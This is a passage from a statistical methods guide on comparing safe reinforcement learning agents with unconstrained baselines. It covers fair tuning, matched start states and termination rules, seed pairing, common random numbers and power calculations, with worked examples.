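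The remedy is to build both agents from one code base, with a switch that turns the safety mechanism on or off. To check the code, researchers can leave the switch on but give the mechanism no effect, for example by holding a Lagrangian multiplier at zero or making a filter let every action through. The agent should then match the baseline up to the usual variation between runs. If it doesn't, the two programs differ in something other than safety. This check would be particularly informative for the Humanoid Height result described earlier, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,437 lower than PPO's although PPO already met the limit. If the gap persisted with the multiplier at zero, the penalty could not be its cause.

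### Easier starts and impossible recoveries

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published safe-RL studies from the original source code. They found that some comparisons gave the safe agents easier initial conditions, some forced the baselines to learn to recover from situations that are unrecoverable in reality, and some tuned only the safe method. When they corrected for these problems, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They name no studies and give no figures for this, so we can't tell from their account how common these problems are.

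Suppose every agent scores 60 from an easy start and 20 from a hard one. A safe agent that only starts in easy positions averages 60, while a baseline that starts in both equally often averages 40. The safe agent appears to be better by 20, even though the two agents have equal ability.

Restricting the safe agent's start states can be legitimate. An action filter can only keep an agent safe if a safe action exists, and a car at full speed one metre from a wall has none. The experimenter should then remove those start states for both agents, add the restriction to the estimand, and test both agents from the same list of start states.

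Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending an episode when the vehicle crashes. They distinguish a crash, from which a vehicle usually can't recover, from breaking a speed limit, from which it can. Some simulations let the agent drive on after a crash, so a baseline that crashes often must also learn to drive a wrecked car, which the safe agent rarely has to do.

Even if a crash ends the episode for both agents, the rule can distort the performance gap between them, depending on the sign of the reward. In a task that gives 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, a crash at step 50 forfeits 950 points. In a task that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches its goal, an agent that crashes at step 50 gets a return of −50, while a careful agent that arrives at step 200 gets −200. The reckless agent appears to be better because the crash stopped the deductions early. One solution is to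 subtract the points for all the remaining steps when an agent crashes, as part of the task reward for both agents.

A library's default rule for ending episodes may differ from the paper's, as happened with Atlantis. Logging the length of every episode for both agents usually exposes this. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving agents equal numbers of environment steps, because an equal number of episodes gives more experience to whichever agent has longer ones. A safe agent that rarely crashes would then get extra training.

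### Tuning only one agent

The settings an experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network, are called hyperparameters. Patterson and colleagues show how a comparison can mislead when only one algorithm has good ones. They ran DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, using default settings from another task. A supposedly new algorithm easily outperformed it. Retuning DQN for Lunar Lander improved it greatly, which showed that much of the gap came from the poor settings. They add that this bias can arise without bad intent, since researchers spend months with their own method and perhaps an afternoon with the baseline.

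Tomilin and colleagues provide a striking example from safe reinforcement learning. Their CRAX benchmark took its default settings from software tuned for unconstrained walking and running. They then varied one setting at a time, with three runs of 300 million steps each. The most important was PPO's clip, which limits how much one update can change the agent's behaviour. At a clip of 0.3, the training objective gives no further credit for raising an action's probability by more than 30%. The returns on the first level of Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards, were:

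| Clip | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with a PID multiplier | P3O | FOCOPS (has no clip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | – |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |

At the default, FOCOPS looks like the best of the four methods by a wide margin, but at 0.1 it is the worst. Although there are only three runs per setting, the jump is so large and so similar across the other three methods that luck probably doesn't explain it. Luck could explain the order of those three at 0.1, because they differ by less than 1 point.

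The same change can reverse the sign of the reward gap. With default settings and ten runs, PPO-Lagrangian returned 26.6 on this task and unconstrained PPO returned 64.5, a loss of 37.9. Replacing 26.6 with the tuned 81.2 turns the loss into a gain of 16.7. Neither figure is a fair estimate, because Tomilin and colleagues did not vary the clip for unconstrained PPO and its return at 0.1 is unknown. Since a constrained agent reached 81.2, PPO at its default fell about 17 short of the best achievable return, and possibly much more.

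None of this showed in the safety cost, which for PPO-Lagrangian was 24.6 at a clip of 0.3 and 24.9 at 0.1, against a limit of 25. An agent can therefore come very close to its limit and still be badly tuned. For PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, the ordinary PPO settings mattered much more than the multiplier's learning rate, though developers of safe methods naturally tune the parts they added. The best of three learning rates for the multiplier brought the return only to 39.4.

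### How the multiplier and the limit affect the ranking

The safety mechanism's settings still need tuning, and the best choice can depend on the cost limit. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, from 0.1 to 10, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task and limit, they picked the value at which the average safety cost crossed the limit. They compared this fixed λ with two rules that adjust λ automatically, the standard Lagrangian update and the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs.

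No method did best in every comparison, and the best method sometimes changed with the cost limit on a single task. In the version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit, the fixed multiplier had a return of 2,862 at a cost limit of 25, between the two automatic rules at 2,746 and 2,965. At a cost limit of 400, its return was 4,089, well above the automatic rules' 2,940 and 3,366. But the spread around 4,089 was ±1,972, so the ranking at this limit is in doubt even with ten runs.

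An experimenter who sees such results before choosing the limit can pick one that makes a preferred method win. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task with at least two limits, one where return changes steeply with the limit and one where it changes little. For their version of Point Push, these limits are 10 and 50, respectively.

Spoor and colleagues also question Stooke and colleagues' report that the PID rule makes results less sensitive to hyperparameters, concluding instead that it needs careful tuning. The evidence does not settle the disagreement. The revised version of Spoor and colleagues' study tests only one PID configuration, with the derivative term switched off. In CRAX, changing one PID setting from 1 to 10 to 30 gave returns of 37.4, 20.8 and 30.1 on Point Push. Much of this apparent sensitivity could be seed noise, because the configuration that returned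 20.8 had returned 31.4 in the shorter sweep above, with three runs each time.

### Picking the best setting inflates its score

Trying many settings creates a bias of its own. Let Ḡ_h be the average return measured for setting h over a few runs. Some of these averages are too high by luck, and picking the highest favours the lucky ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big]$$

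Choosing the setting with the best average return, then reporting that average, tends to overstate the setting's true return. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. Suppose all settings are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is 4, and each setting gets three runs. The best average will exceed the true return by 2.7 on average with 5 settings, 4.5 with 25, and 5.8 with 100. A researcher who tries 25 settings for the safe agent and one for the baseline will typically find a gain of 4.5 even if the safety mechanism has no effect.

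Testing both agents with the same number of settings removes this advantage only if their scores vary equally between runs. If the safe agent's standard deviation is 8 instead of 4, its excess doubles to 9.1 and the false gain is 4.5 again.

The usual solution has two stages. The experimenter first tries all the settings on one set of seeds and picks the best-scoring one for each agent. They then retrain each agent with its chosen setting on new seeds and report only those results. Because the new seeds did not influence the choice, the results give an unbiased estimate of how the chosen setting performs.

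Retraining can also reveal that the multiplier was poorly chosen. Spoor and colleagues used a smoothed curve to choose a fixed multiplier that should have produced a safety cost of 25 on a task where a robot drives in circles. The agents they trained with it had an average cost of 4.75.

Patterson and colleagues point out that the second stage ignores uncertainty about which setting is best. A hundred new runs may give a very narrow interval for the chosen setting, even though a better one may have scored lower in the first stage by chance. They propose resampling the first-stage runs with replacement many times and picking a winner each time. This shows how much the tuning result depends on luck, but the average of the winning scores is still biased upwards, by the same inequality as before, so the reported gap should still come from new seeds.

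The seed is never a setting to tune. A good learning rate will probably help the next run too, but any change to the code or hardware can erase a lucky seed's advantage. Someone who plans to train ten agents and deploy the best one may reasonably want to know how well that one will perform. They should then compare the best of ten safe agents with the best of ten baselines, and count each group of ten as one observation.

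### Same settings or separate tuning

A comparison can be very unfair even when both agents have identical settings. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300. PPO's return fell from 2,790 to 61, while the return of one TRPO implementation rose only slightly, from 2,828 to 2,909. Someone who compared the two using only the larger network could have concluded that PPO cannot learn the task.

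Whether to retune the agents before comparing them depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. An engineer who wants to add a safety filter to an existing agent without retuning it needs to know the performance gap at that agent's current settings. Someone who would retune after adding the safety mechanism needs to compare each agent at its own best settings, found with the same number of settings tried, runs per setting and training steps. Each combination of parameter values counts as one setting, so if the safe method is tried with three learning rates and two penalty weights, the baseline should also get six settings.

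Experimenters can rarely treat two methods completely equally, because they know one better. Patterson and colleagues suggest handicapping one's own method, so that any advantage it still shows is a lower bound on its true advantage. When measuring the reward gap between a safe agent and a baseline, the experimenter should give the extra tuning to the baseline if the claim is that the gap is small, and to the safe agent if the claim is that it is large.

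### A worked plan

Suppose we want to know how much performance PPO-Lagrangian loses relative to PPO on Point Push at a limit of 25, with each agent at its own best settings. A fair experiment could go as follows.

1. Write both agents in one code base, with the same start states, ending rules and number of training steps.
2. List the settings to try. In the CRAX sweep, the best clip was 0.1, the lowest value tested. Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range when the best value lies at its edge, so the list should go lower. Clips of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, two learning rates and two levels of extra exploration make 12 combinations. The multiplier's own learning rate mattered less, so it can stay at its default, and both agents then try the same 12.
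3. Train every combination on seeds 1 to 3, which takes 72 runs. For PPO, pick the highest average return. For PPO-Lagrangian, pick the highest among the combinations that meet the limit.
4. Train the two winners on seeds 101 to 110. These 20 runs alone supply the reported gap.
5. Train PPO-Lagrangian with its multiplier held at zero, on the same ten seeds and with PPO's winning settings, and check that it matches PPO.

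The plan takes 102 runs. Tomilin and colleagues report that a PPO run of 500 million steps on one of their tasks takes 13 minutes on a single GPU. At that speed, the whole plan would take about 22 hours. If the tuning stage would take too long on a slower simulator, the experimenter can shorten the list of settings, as long as they do so for both agents.

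## Training both agents on the same seeds

In a paired design, each seed starts one run with the safety mechanism and one without, rather than each agent getting its own set of seeds. The analysis then uses the difference in reward within each pair. If seeds that produce high reward for the baseline also tend to do so for the constrained agent, the shared variation cancels and the reward gap becomes much easier to measure. If the two agents' rewards are unrelated across seeds, pairing only makes the confidence interval wider.

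### The paired estimator and its variance

Let Y₁ᵢ be the return of the constrained agent trained on seed i, averaged over its test episodes, and Y₀ᵢ the return of the baseline trained on the same seed. With n seeds, the paired estimate of the reward gap is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_{1i} - Y_{0i})$$

For a given set of runs, pairing does not change the estimate, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It changes only the uncertainty of the estimate.

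Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the two agents' returns across seeds, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between those returns. It is 1 if the baseline's return on a seed perfectly predicts the constrained agent's, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is ρσ₁σ₀. The seeds are independent of one another, so averaging n differences divides the variance by n:

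$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

The term with ρ disappears when the two agents use separate seeds, so if their standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would, but a correlation of −0.5 increases it by half.

Unequal standard deviations limit the gain from sharing seeds. If the standard deviation of returns is 6 for the baseline and 2 for the constrained agent, even a perfect correlation only reduces the variance of a single difference from 40 to 16, because a lucky seed raises the baseline's return three times as much as the constrained agent's.

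### Five pairs worked through

In this invented example, both agents train on the same five seeds:

| Seed | Baseline | Constrained agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 26.0 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 21.9 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 23.1 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 15.7 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 24.8 | −4.2 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 22.3 | −3.70 |

The squared deviations of the differences from −3.70 add up to 3.62. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.905 and a standard deviation of 0.951, so the standard error is 0.951/√5 = 0.425. The multiplier for five observations is 2.776, so the paired 95% interval is −3.70 ± 1.18, or −4.88 to −2.52.

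An analyst who ignored the pairing would probably use Welch's interval, which allows the two groups to have different variances, here 22.29 for the baseline and 16.08 for the constrained agent. The standard error is √((22.29 + 16.08)/5) = 2.77, the multiplier is about 2.32, and the interval runs from about −10.1 to 2.7. This interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive, whereas the paired analysis of the same ten returns gives a clear loss.

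The correlation in this table is 0.99, mostly because both agents do badly on seed 4. Matching the precision of these five pairs with separate seeds would take about 210 runs of each agent. A correlation this high is unusual, so it is a poor basis for planning an experiment. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3, the paired interval would be −3.70 ± 6.45, no narrower than Welch's ± 6.42.

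### The price of pairing

Pairing turns ten returns into five differences, which leaves less information for estimating the standard deviation. Statisticians count this information in degrees of freedom. Five differences have 4, while two separate groups of five have 8 if their variances are equal. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger multiplier. Writing t_k for the multiplier with k degrees of freedom, the paired interval is typically narrower only if

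$$t_{n-1}\sqrt{1-\rho} < t_{2n-2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > 1 - \left(\frac{t_{2n-2}}{t_{n-1}}\right)^2$$

| Pairs | Multiplier with pairing | Multiplier without | Correlation needed | Extra width if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 20 | 2.093 | 2.024 | 0.06 | 3% |

With three seeds, pairing the two agents' results by seed is risky because it helps only if those results are strongly correlated. Pairing is a sensible default with ten or more seeds, since it loses little statistical power even if the correlation is weak.

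Tests that do not assume a bell curve have a further limit when there are few pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies how language models respond to random rewards, uses a sign-flip test. If the treatment has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five pairs give only 32 combinations. The five losses in the example all have the same sign, the most extreme result possible, but the two-sided p-value is still 2/32, or about 0.06. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

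Experimenters should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the returns. If they compute both 95% intervals and report the narrower one, it will cover the true gap less than 95% of the time. If they plan an unpaired analysis, they should give the agents different seeds, because the unpaired interval will be too narrow if shared seeds make the agents' returns negatively correlated.

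### Why equal seeds can give unrelated runs

Two agents trained with the same seed can still face different random conditions. Suppose the seed produces the sequence 0.21, 0.84, 0.55, 0.09. The baseline uses the first two numbers for its initial weights and the third, 0.55, for its start position. The constrained agent has an extra network that predicts safety cost, so it uses the first three numbers for weights and the fourth, 0.09, for its start position. Every later number is also used for a different purpose in each agent.

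Patterson and colleagues describe this failure in Puddle World, a small navigation task. Adding a second output to an agent's network changes how many random numbers it uses at the start. If the whole program shares one random number generator, the two agents then begin in different places and receive very different data, even though both runs use seed 0.

Their remedy is to give the agent and the environment separate random-number generators. The extra weights then draw only on the agent's generator, so both agents still get the same start states. The experimenter can also use separate generators for initial weights, exploration and the sampling of stored experience.

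Separate generators can still fall out of step. If the environment's generator supplies both the layout of each episode and the noise at each step, an agent with longer episodes uses more numbers before its next layout. Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same problem when they compare a population with and without a vaccine. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, solve it by computing each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

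$$U_{\text{event}} = g(\text{seed},\ \text{event label})$$

With a label such as "layout of episode 50", the layout is the same for both agents however many steps came before it.

Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a placebo check. Simulating a vaccine with no effect should produce exactly the same epidemic as simulating no vaccine, and any difference means the random numbers are misaligned. In safe reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to run the constrained agent with its multiplier held at zero, as in the code check described earlier. If the random number generators stay synchronized and the hardware is deterministic, the agent's learning curve should match the baseline's exactly, not just on average.

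Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, ran such a check by accident when they trained PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated race track whose easiest level has no safety cost. The final returns on the three seeds were 2.01, 0.91 and 1.95 for both agents.

### Aligned numbers, diverging agents

Even perfectly aligned random numbers may produce little correlation between the two agents' results, because the agents learn to behave differently. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, aligned every random draw in three disease simulations, which in some uses cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. But a simulated person's chance of infection follows fixed rules, while a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour. Once the safety penalty changes one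 update, the two agents diverge, as runs with different rounding errors do.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a shared exploration seed can quickly lose its benefit in an environment with its own randomness. Both agents explore with the same random actions at the same time steps, but they are soon in different states, where those actions have different consequences. The researchers thought that, of the shared sources of chance, only the initial weights might have a lasting effect, but sharing the weights alone did not reduce the variance much.

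Hardware sets another limit. If two runs of the same program with the same seed differ, so will two runs of different programs. Let κ₁ be the correlation between the returns of two constrained agents trained on the same seeds, and κ₀ the same for two baselines. If the remaining noise is independent between runs, then

$$\rho \le \sqrt{\kappa_1\,\kappa_0}$$

When repeating each agent's training gives a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two agents cannot exceed 0.5.

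Tetteh and Fleming found that returns differed by as much as 47% across five runs with identical settings on the middle level of the race track. On the hardest level, they trained the same agent twice on each of five seeds. The correlation between the two sets of safety costs, calculated from their published results, is 0.74 for the last training epoch but −0.38 for the average over the last ten epochs. Five seeds are too few to estimate the correlation well, but these results give no reason to expect a seed to have a consistent effect on this task.

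### Difference curves

Patterson and colleagues recommend the paired t-test, which checks whether the mean difference is zero, but prefer an interval because it also shows how large the difference is. They apply the idea to whole learning curves by comparing DQN with a related algorithm, EQRC, on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The two curves look nearly identical early in training when plotted separately, but plotting the difference between them, with a single interval around it, shows much more clearly when one algorithm is ahead.

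The same plot works well for a safety mechanism, with the constrained agent's return minus the baseline's on the vertical axis. If the mechanism slows early learning but doesn't reduce the final return, the curve would dip below zero and then return to it. The 95% level applies to each point separately, so a long curve may differ significantly from zero at some points by chance.

### The TaxAI study

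The most detailed evidence that pairing can work comes from economics. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government agent learns a tax policy while 100 households learn how much to work and save. One version of the government could also pay a universal basic income. For each of three objectives (raising gross domestic product (GDP), reducing inequality, or both), the two versions trained on the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs.

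Correlations across seeds ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The table gives results for two objectives. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

| Objective | Outcome | Correlation | Effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Wealth Gini | 0.681 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| GDP | GDP per person (×10⁵) | 0.917 | 1.48 | −1.71 to 4.66 | −9.18 to 12.13 |
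| Both | Wealth Gini | 0.963 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Both | GDP per person (×10⁵) | 0.993 | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |

The two intervals in each row are centred on the same estimate and differ only in how they treat the variation. Under the combined objective, the drop in wealth inequality is distinguishable from zero only with the paired interval. For GDP per person, pairing makes the interval ten times narrower.

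Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The outcomes support this explanation. Under the combined objective, the median difference in GDP between the two versions on the same seed was about 6% of the variation between seeds.

The high correlations in the economic simulator TaxAI are a reason to measure ρ in safe reinforcement learning, but a poor basis for assuming its value. A basic income adds one action to a government that already sets several taxes, and apparently leaves the rest of its policy much the same, whereas a safety constraint may change what the agent does from the first few updates. Sharma also expects weaker correlations for raw rewards than for broad economic totals, and the reward gap is a difference in raw reward.

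According to the study, pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. This is true of the variance, but it leaves out the larger t multiplier, which widens the paired confidence interval. The interval is only about 3% wider with 22 pairs, which hardly matters, but it would be 20% wider with five.

### Seed correlations in safe reinforcement learning

No study of a standard deep-RL or safe-RL benchmark appears to report the correlation between two agents' returns across seeds. But some report results for each seed, so the correlation can be calculated from them.

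Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the same three seeds, on the hardest level of the race track. Across seeds, the two agents' returns in the last training epoch have a correlation above 0.99. When the same agents were tested with random exploration switched off, the correlation was about −0.3. No agent completed even the first stage of the track, so all these returns are small. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation. Even if the true correlation is zero and returns follow a bell curve, 29% of samples of three pairs would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9.

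Their largest matched comparison uses ten seeds to test two safe agents in heavy simulated traffic, PPO-Lagrangian with and without an extra reward from a model that judges camera images. The extra reward reduced the share of test episodes with a safety cost above 100, four times the limit, from 31.6% to 19.4%. The correlation between the two agents' results across seeds was −0.29. The paired interval for the change runs from −25.1 to 0.7 percentage points, and Welch's interval, which ignores the pairing, runs from −22.9 to −1.5. Only the paired interval includes zero, so the improvement is uncertain once the pairing is taken into account.

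The correlation is negative only because of seed 789, on which the share rose from 14% to 40%. The share fell on the other nine seeds, and without seed 789 the correlation would be +0.15. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation from all ten pairs runs from −0.78 to 0.42, so the data are compatible with pairing helping, hurting or making no difference.

The two agents' average safety costs had a correlation of −0.31 across the ten seeds. Their returns probably behaved similarly, because an agent's average safety cost predicted its average return almost perfectly across all 36 runs in this driving simulator.

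The correlation between paired runs is hard to estimate precisely from a pilot experiment. If ten pairs give a correlation of 0.5, the approximate interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86, so it is risky to assume a high correlation when choosing the number of runs.

Researchers could build better evidence by publishing the return for every seed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares eight methods trained on the same ten seeds and reports an interval for each method. Readers cannot calculate a paired interval from these intervals alone, because they do not show how the methods' results vary together. An analyst who has the individual returns should keep the two agents' returns from each seed together when resampling for a bootstrap interval.

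### Pairing from a shared checkpoint

Two runs can share their early training as well as a seed. The experimenter trains a baseline, saves a checkpoint, and continues from it twice, once with the safety mechanism and once without. The checkpoint should include everything that affects further training, such as the optimiser state and any stored experience. Both continuations need the same number of steps, or the effect of extra training would be attributed to the mechanism.

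Because the two continuations start with the same skills, their returns will often be more strongly correlated than those of two runs from scratch. This correlation may weaken as training goes on. Klein and colleagues observed this in disease simulations that used a single random number generator. Runs that were identical before an intervention quickly lost their correlation after they first differed.

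This design estimates the effect of adding the mechanism to an agent that already knows the task, so it suits an engineer who plans to do that. It can't replace training from scratch, because a penalty may stop a new agent from ever discovering a skill that the checkpoint already has. The measured performance loss could then be much smaller than the loss for an agent trained under the constraint from the start.

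Several continuations from one checkpoint do not count as independent observations of the algorithm. Let τ be the standard deviation of the mechanism's true effect across checkpoints, and σ_f that of the random difference between two continuations from the same checkpoint. With K checkpoints from separate training runs and m pairs of continuations from each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{K\,m}$$

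Suppose τ = 2 and σ_f = 3. The standard error is 2.11 with twenty pairs from a single checkpoint and 0.92 with two pairs from each of ten checkpoints. Using ten checkpoints requires more initial training, but a single checkpoint can't reveal whether the effect depends on the starting agent.

### Pairing by test episodes

Researchers can also test trained agents on the same episodes, whether or not the agents trained on the same seeds. In *ForceHarness* (2026), a study of robot control, each test seed fixes the layout and a hidden variable, so every method faces the same 20 situations. The study compares successes with McNemar's test, which uses only the episodes where one method succeeds and the other fails.

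Testing two particular agents on the same episodes can make the comparison between them much more precise. With the earlier standard deviation of 10 between episodes and 100 separate test episodes for each agent, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of 1.41. If both face the same 100 episodes and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.63.

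However, the result describes only those two agents, not the algorithms that produced them. If each agent has five training runs whose rewards have a standard deviation of 4, and each run gets 100 test episodes, the standard error of the reward gap is 2.61. Removing all random variation between test episodes would reduce it only to 2.53, while a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' training runs on the same seed would reduce it to 1.90.

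Shared test episodes are still useful because they rule out the test set as the cause of a difference. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied language models that train on their own answers, and counted how many problems each model lost the ability to solve for every problem it learned to solve. With one training method, the ratio was 0.61 for the first seed and 1.53 and 1.33 for the other two. The first seed had been tested on a larger set of problems, which could have explained why only its ratio was below 1. On the same 175 problems as the others, its ratio was 0.55, so the difference came from the training seed.

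The experimenter should check that equal test seeds really produce equal episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found three ways in which they may not:

- One of their simulators, Bullet Safety-Gym, ignored the requested seed when it placed the robot, so they could not match episodes at all.
- The traffic simulator, MetaDrive, used the seed for the map but could draw new traffic at every reset.
- MetaDrive also carried over information from one episode to the next, so an episode could depend on those before it.

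The MetaDrive experiments used fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for every episode. With this setup, five repeated episodes gave identical returns, safety costs and lengths. However, the simulator converted test seeds 10000 to 10049 into scenarios 0 to 49, which belonged to the training pool. The comparison was still matched because both agents faced the same episodes, but it did not measure how either would perform on unfamiliar roads.

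## Choosing the number of training runs

With too few training runs, an experimenter can miss a real loss of performance or find one that does not exist. The number of runs needed depends on how much the reward gap varies between runs, how small a gap is worth detecting, and how often the experimenter is willing to be wrong. Pairing reduces this number when the two agents' returns are correlated.

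### False positives, false negatives and power

In a significance test, researchers assume that the true gap is zero and reject that assumption if the p-value falls below a threshold α, usually 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the true gap is zero, and its probability is α if the test's assumptions hold. A false negative is a non-significant result when the gap is real, and its probability is β. An experiment's power, 1 − β, is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

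False negatives matter especially because researchers may mistake a non-significant gap for proof that a safety mechanism doesn't reduce performance. Suppose a mechanism lowers the return by 2 on average, and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 4. An experiment with five pairs would have about 14% power, so roughly six out of seven such experiments would find no significant loss.

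Experiments that find a significant loss would exaggerate it. If the standard deviation of the five differences is 4, their average must be at least 4.97 from zero to be significant. The reported loss would then be at least about two and a half times the true loss.

### The formula for the number of pairs

Let σ_D be the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ the smallest gap the experimenter wants to detect. With n pairs, the standard error of the average difference is σ_D/√n. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of that line. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors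 and solving for n gives

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2} = 7.85\,\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ_D = 4 and δ = 2, the formula gives 31.4, which rounds up to 32 pairs. It treats σ_D as known, but we estimate σ_D from the same runs, so we use the larger multiplier of the t-distribution. This adds about two pairs (half of 1.96²), for a total of 34 pairs, or 68 training runs.

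The required number grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. Many experimenters have a fixed budget and need to turn the calculation around. The table gives the smallest gap that a paired t-test detects with 80% power:

| Pairs | Smallest gap, in units of σ_D | Smallest gap if σ_D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.27 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 6.7 |
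| 10 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.1 |

The same formula works for agents trained on separate seeds if σ_D² is the sum of the two agents' variances. If each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 4, detecting a gap of 2 takes 64 runs of each agent.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the paired formula with the constant rounded to 8 and recommends at least ten seeds in any case. One figure caption in the guide understates the number of pairs needed to reliably detect a gap of 0.2σ_D, giving nearly 80 when the guide's formula gives 200. With 80 pairs, the power would be slightly above 40%.

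δ should be based on the decision that depends on the result. For example, it could be the number of goals per episode a warehouse operator could lose without caring. The gap seen in a few early runs is a poor basis for δ because it is noisy, and experimenters are more likely to continue when it happens to look large.

### The pilot and its unreliable standard deviation

Nobody knows σ_D in advance, so the usual approach is to train a few pairs as a pilot and use their standard deviation s. With three pairs, this estimate is nearly worthless. If the differences follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true σ_D runs from 0.52s to 6.28s, and the required number of pairs depends on the square. Suppose the pilot gives s = 4 and the experimenter wants to detect a gap of 2:

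| Pairs in the pilot | 95% interval for σ_D | Pairs needed (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25.1 | 9 to 1,241 |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 12 to 260 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 | 15 to 105 |
| 20 | 3.0 to 5.8 | 19 to 67 |

Small pilots also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, which can lead to planning too few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, calculated that 17 runs of each agent give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between two separately seeded agents. A five-run pilot can easily put the standard deviation 40% too low. The calculation then gives seven runs, for which the real power is slightly below 50%. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test needs about 21 runs of each agent instead of 17.

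One of their real pilots shows the same instability. They compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one adding noise to the agent's actions and the other to its network weights. The standard deviations were 1,341 and 990 with five runs each, and 1,086 and 1,454 with ten runs each, so the version with noisy weights looked less variable at five runs but more variable at ten.

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs per agent in the pilot, and then more runs than the formula gives. Twenty pilot runs often take too much compute. An alternative that takes less is to run a smaller pilot and plan with a pessimistic value of σ_D. After a ten-pair pilot with s = 4, we can be 80% confident that σ_D is below 5.2, and planning with that value gives 53 pairs instead of 32.

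### Which tests work with few runs

All this assumes that the test has a 5% false-positive rate. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference, with p = 0.031 from Welch's t-test and a bootstrap interval of 259 to 1,564.

A single false positive may be bad luck, so they also collected 42 runs of one DDPG program, repeatedly split them into two random groups, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap gives more false positives because it estimates the spread from only a few scores and doesn't account for the error in that estimate. With two groups of five, its interval is typically about 24% narrower than the t-interval.

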